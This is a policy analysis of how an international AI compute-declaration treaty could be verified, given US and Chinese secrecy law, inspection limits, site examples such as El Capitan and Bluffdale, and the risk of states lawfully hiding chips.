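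A third design would use machines to inspect the secret data and report only an agreed fact to the other government, such as that no training run had exceeded the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes devices that both sides have vetted. A device on the cables between chips would compare the data passing through with the work the operator had declared. Alternatively, sensors would measure power use, and a small cluster guarded by both sides would repeat parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched.

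This would help most with secrecy law, because the president or the Central Military Commission would need to release only the result. The Atomic Energy Act could still be a problem at the weapons laboratories, because sending weapons calculations to a cluster that China helped to guard might count as giving China Restricted Data. People would have to enter the building to install and maintain the devices, so the visitor rules and a private owner's right to refuse would still apply. Congress would probably need to require companies to accept the devices.

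Each side would also have to trust the equipment. The British and Norwegian method for seals could help. Inspectors would choose devices at random, dismantle some and let the host install the rest. But the host would probably not let a used device leave, since it might have stored secrets, so inspectors could dismantle only unused ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Their proposals also cover thousands of chips running for months, a much larger scale than the limit of 16 H100s.

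Even a fact that a government agrees to share can reveal more than it intended. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better AI analysis will help states detect violations but also infer other secrets from the same data. For example, a weekly power reading from a military data centre might show a rival when an operation was being planned. Releasing less data would protect the secret but leave more doubt about compliance. Daley compares this trade-off with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

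### What managed access cannot hide

Managed access limits what inspectors see at a site that other states already know about. In a challenge inspection, the accuser has named the site, so the host cannot plausibly deny that it exists, as Cooper observed. But a state that declares a secret data centre may give its rivals an address they did not have. Covers and sealed devices can protect what is inside the building, but they cannot make the address secret again. An exclusion like the one in the American agreement with the IAEA could keep the address secret, but only by leaving the site out of the declaration.

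## What would be left of an AI compute declaration after these limits?

The United States could lawfully declare many of its government AI facilities, but the entries it omitted or cut short would be the ones a rival most wanted to see. Five American sites show how large those gaps might be.

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every government AI facility above 1,000 H100-equivalents and open it to routine and challenge inspections. Suppose also that Congress makes companies report their chips and copies the warrant rules and the national security exception from the chemical weapons act. The declaration might follow the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would give each state 120 days to file a register of the location, type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would then update the register at least every 90 days.

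### Five American sites

Aurora, a supercomputer for open science at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, would be easy to declare. It is one of the largest machines after El Capitan, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). The Energy Department publishes its location and its count of more than 60,000 graphics chips, and researchers from other countries can apply to use it. A contractor manages the laboratory, but the government owns it and could admit inspectors.

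El Capitan, the weapons computer at Livermore, is almost as easy to declare. Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 44,544 processors, each about as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of peak speed, the machine could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in about 16 hours. According to the laboratory (LLNL, 2024), its planned uses include AI assistants trained on classified data and work on the W87-1 and W93 warheads.

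The law bars Chinese inspectors from El Capitan's hall, but the chips themselves are not very secret. After the dedication ceremony in January 2025, the laboratory let a reporter take pictures in an area where phones are normally forbidden, as ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* describes. The visit probably took place before the machine began classified work, so it is weak evidence that the laboratory would allow a similar one now.

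The National Security Agency's data centre at Bluffdale is a harder case because its chip count is secret. Its design load is about 65 megawatts. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site could run at most about 45,000 of them. It may run far fewer, since much of the equipment could be for storage. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which would let the same power supply support about four times as much computing after three years.

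The Air Force's supercomputing centre on Maui, which the University of Hawaii managed for years, is a public example of a military site run by a contractor. The Pentagon publishes the specifications of many of its research supercomputers, so much of the declaration entry for such a site would be simple. Any machines reserved for secret work would need separate clearance, and the contractor could insist on a warrant for its own offices.

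Leased cloud capacity has the most complicated legal position, and it may also involve the most chips. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for federal agencies. This would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts to its government cloud, which has separate regions for Secret and Top Secret work. That is enough power for about 900,000 H100s, or 20 times as many chips as El Capitan has. Amazon did not say how much of the new capacity was for classified work, but even a third of it could power several times as many chips as El Capitan has.

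Agencies also have a good reason to hide which buildings they use. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not that was true, an agency could cite the attack as a reason to keep its name off a list of buildings.

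The president's power to refuse an inspection would apply to all five sites, so the table lists only the other obstacles.

| Site | Declaration | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection | Who could remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open science: Aurora | None | Background checks on some inspectors | Background checks on some inspectors | The Energy Department |
| Weapons laboratory: El Capitan | None for the chip count; nuclear secrecy law for proof of what it computes | Ban on Chinese visitors; nuclear secrecy law | Nuclear secrecy law; the visitor ban too, unless the treaty keeps Chinese citizens off the team | The energy secretary, visitor by visitor; Congress |
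| Intelligence agency: Bluffdale | Classified chip count | Secrecy rules inside the building | Secrecy rules inside the building | The president |
| Contractor-run military site: Maui | Classification of any secret machines | Secrecy rules; an administrative warrant for the contractor's own rooms | Secrecy rules; a criminal warrant for the contractor's own rooms | The president, for secrecy; the contractor, by consenting |
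| Leased cloud capacity | Classified link between the agency and the building | Secrecy rules; an administrative warrant if the company refuses | Secrecy rules; a criminal warrant if the company refuses | The president, for secrecy; the company, by consenting |

If the president released nothing that is now secret, the American declaration would have complete entries for Aurora and the unclassified machines on Maui, and a nearly complete one for El Capitan. Bluffdale's entry would have an address but no chip count. The leased halls would appear as ordinary commercial buildings, with nothing to link them to an agency.

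The declaration would shrink further if Congress also copied its 2006 ban on declaring sensitive Defense and Energy Department sites to nuclear inspectors. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so its Bluffdale site could be left off, along with El Capitan and the secret machines on Maui.

### What outsiders know about Chinese sites

China also has supercomputers for open science, at national centres in cities such as Guangzhou and Wuxi, but it publishes less about the newest ones. By 2021 it reportedly had two machines roughly comparable to Aurora, and it entered neither in the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers.

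The best public evidence about military computing comes from purchasing records. The research firm WireScreen examined 3,800 of them and found more than 500 instances of Chinese military units seeking Nvidia chips, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. Some of those units simulate nuclear explosions, so they are the closest known counterpart to El Capitan's users. Others carry out cyberattacks, as the National Security Agency's military partners do.

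ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, based on thousands of procurement documents that the PLA published over three years, concluded that the Chinese military is acquiring advanced American chips. A request for chips does not prove that they arrived, but such records could help expose a Chinese declaration that listed no chips at these units. They could not show that a longer list was complete, and the PLA could stop publishing them.

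In China it is also hard to tell commercial sites from military ones. The company Strider describes a network of more than 250 AI data centres and identifies 856 organisations behind China's AI development, many with ties to the PLA, defence contractors or firms under sanctions. Strider sells intelligence about such ties, so it has a commercial interest in finding them, and a tie does not mean that the PLA uses a particular building. For a leased hall, a Chinese declaration would have the same weakness as an American one, because it could list the building without naming the military customer. The Central Military Commission could release the customer's name, and no private owner could keep inspectors out.

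### A hypothetical state with a million chips

In a hypothetical example, a state has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in public and private hands, about half of what China had at the end of 2025. The treaty contains an exclusion like the one in the American agreement with the IAEA, so the state may lawfully leave out secret sites without reporting how many chips they hold. It leaves out either 10 or 30 percent of its chips. Inspectors confirm that everything it declares is true.

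The state's rival also makes its own estimate of the total from sales records, satellite images and power use. The estimate is centred on the true figure, with a margin of 15 percent either way, so the rival believes the state has between 850,000 and 1,150,000 chips.

| | 10 percent withheld | 30 percent withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chips declared and confirmed | 900,000 | 700,000 |
| Chips actually withheld | 100,000 | 300,000 |
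| What the rival can conclude about withheld chips | Between 0 and 250,000 | Between 150,000 and 450,000 |
| Time the withheld chips need for 10^24 operations | 7 hours | Just over 2 hours |

At 10 percent, the rival cannot tell whether the state has withheld anything. At 30 percent, it knows at least 150,000 chips are missing, but not whether the state has used the exclusion properly or is cheating. More inspections of declared sites would not help, because they would only confirm the 700,000 chips the rival already knows about.

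A margin of 15 percent is also optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. The uncertainty about smuggling alone exceeds the entire stock in this example. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, reports that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through several channels, including universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

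Searching for the missing chips would be slow. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A state could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart warn that separate clusters of that size could train a model together. They also cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which is more than enough for 5,000 H100s.

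The doubt grows if both states use the same exclusion. Suppose each has 1,000,000 chips and withholds 100,000. Each must allow for up to 250,000 hidden chips on the other side, so a cautious defence ministry might decide to hide 250,000 of its own. Its rival would then see a declaration of 750,000, allow for up to 400,000 hidden chips, and hide that many itself. If both continued this way, each would be hiding 550,000 chips, more than half of its stock, after three rounds. If each began by withholding 30 percent of its chips, each would be hiding more than half after two rounds.

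Real governments would probably move more slowly, since secure buildings are expensive and companies need most of the chips for their customers. But suspicion would push them in this direction, and an exclusion without a limit would not stop them. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

The treaty could reduce the problem by capping the number of chips each state may exclude and making it report that number, without the chips' locations. The rival could then compare the state's full total, including the excluded chips, with its own estimate. The rival still could not count the excluded chips, but a false total would violate the treaty, and a whistleblower or sales records might expose it. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody records, which follow chips from one owner to the next, could work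 even when a state spreads its chips over many small sites.

Without a cap, a state could hide more chips legally than it could by cheating. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that, even if the United States enforced its policies well, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in the year before a deal without leaving unambiguous evidence. A comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Lawfully withholding 30 percent of that would hide 2.7 percent of the world's total, nearly twice the top of the range for cheating. The United States has a much larger share, so it could hide even more.

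### Where the chemical weapons comparison breaks down

The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy the weapons it covered, so information about a declared depot lost value every year. Members have declared 97 former production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, according to Scher and colleagues. By contrast, an agency that declares a data centre will keep using it and replacing its chips, so a new register every 90 days would regularly give rivals new information.

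Nuclear arms control is a closer match in this respect. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union declared missiles they meant to keep. They exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a separate classified agreement, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. So rivals can confidentially declare weapons that are still in service.

A missile silo has one purpose, and satellites can see it. Daley contrasts silos with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and places AI clusters between the two. Outsiders can see a large cluster's building and power lines, but the same chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking one training run could learn which sites support national security work and how quickly the host country could mobilise its computing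 power.

A cluster's work can also change without anyone moving a chip. In 2024 El Capitan's first users worked on Livermore's "CZ" (Collaboration Zone) network, according to *El Capitan System Readiness*. That network is unclassified, but the machine's main job is now classified. If a treaty excluded sites because of the work they did, an agency could remove a declared machine from the register by giving it a secret task. Livermore partly avoids mixing the two kinds of work by running a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, for unclassified research, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*. A treaty could require such separation, but it would be expensive for a cloud company that moves customers between chips all day.

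Commercial AI training may move into classified sites too. The Pentagon was planning secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to ScatterAI's *Pentagon Plans to Open Classified Data Vaults to Commercial AI Trainers* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If the plan went ahead, an exclusion for classified sites would cover places where companies do the kind of work the treaty was meant to limit.

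The chemical weapons record is still a good guide to domestic law, because the Senate's two-thirds vote and the Fourth Amendment work the same way whatever the inspectors are looking for, but not to how willing agencies would be to cooperate.

### Would broad exceptions defeat the purpose?

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that political will is the only thing missing for a deal. They propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to work logs, code and records of computer use. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that known projects declare. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

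The president could remove most of the American legal obstacles to a declaration, and Chinese leaders could remove nearly all of theirs. There is also a precedent for sharing secret data, since Washington gave Moscow secret chemical weapons figures in 1989. On the technical side, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, but it describes severe political barriers in sensitive areas such as weapons.

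Choussat and Khoja's plan is about companies, and its check for hidden projects works only if no large group of chips is exempt from declaration. If sales records show 1,000,000 chips and the declaration lists 700,000, the missing 300,000 are suspicious only if the state had to declare them. Choussat and Khoja also play down the risk to trade secrets by arguing that spies can steal them anyway. An intelligence agency would not accept that argument about its own data centre.

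The opposing view is that broad exceptions would leave a declaration nearly worthless. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Daley adds that opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make agencies more afraid of spying. The American record gives this view some support, because Congress widened the exceptions when it implemented both the chemical weapons treaty and the nuclear inspection agreement.

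Before the September 2026 summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement, while Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw an opening for narrow cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The summit produced an incident channel but no duty to declare chips, which suggests that the will for a declaration is currently missing. This does not settle the dispute, because it does not show what the law would allow if the will existed.

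How much would be left depends largely on the treaty's purpose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* leaves open whether an agreement would exempt military AI, and suggests that verification would have to be especially robust if military AI were included. An exemption would make a treaty easier to verify, but only because the treaty would cover less. Each state would have to use its own intelligence services to monitor other states' exempt sites. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, already recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help.

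A treaty meant to warn states about very large training runs could tolerate a small exclusion. If the state with 1,000,000 chips could exclude 1 percent of them, the 10,000 hidden chips would need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, and its rival might notice before then. The same chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. A ban on training runs of that size, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, could not safely leave even 1 percent of chips unchecked, so its members would have to accept some form of verification inside their secret sites.
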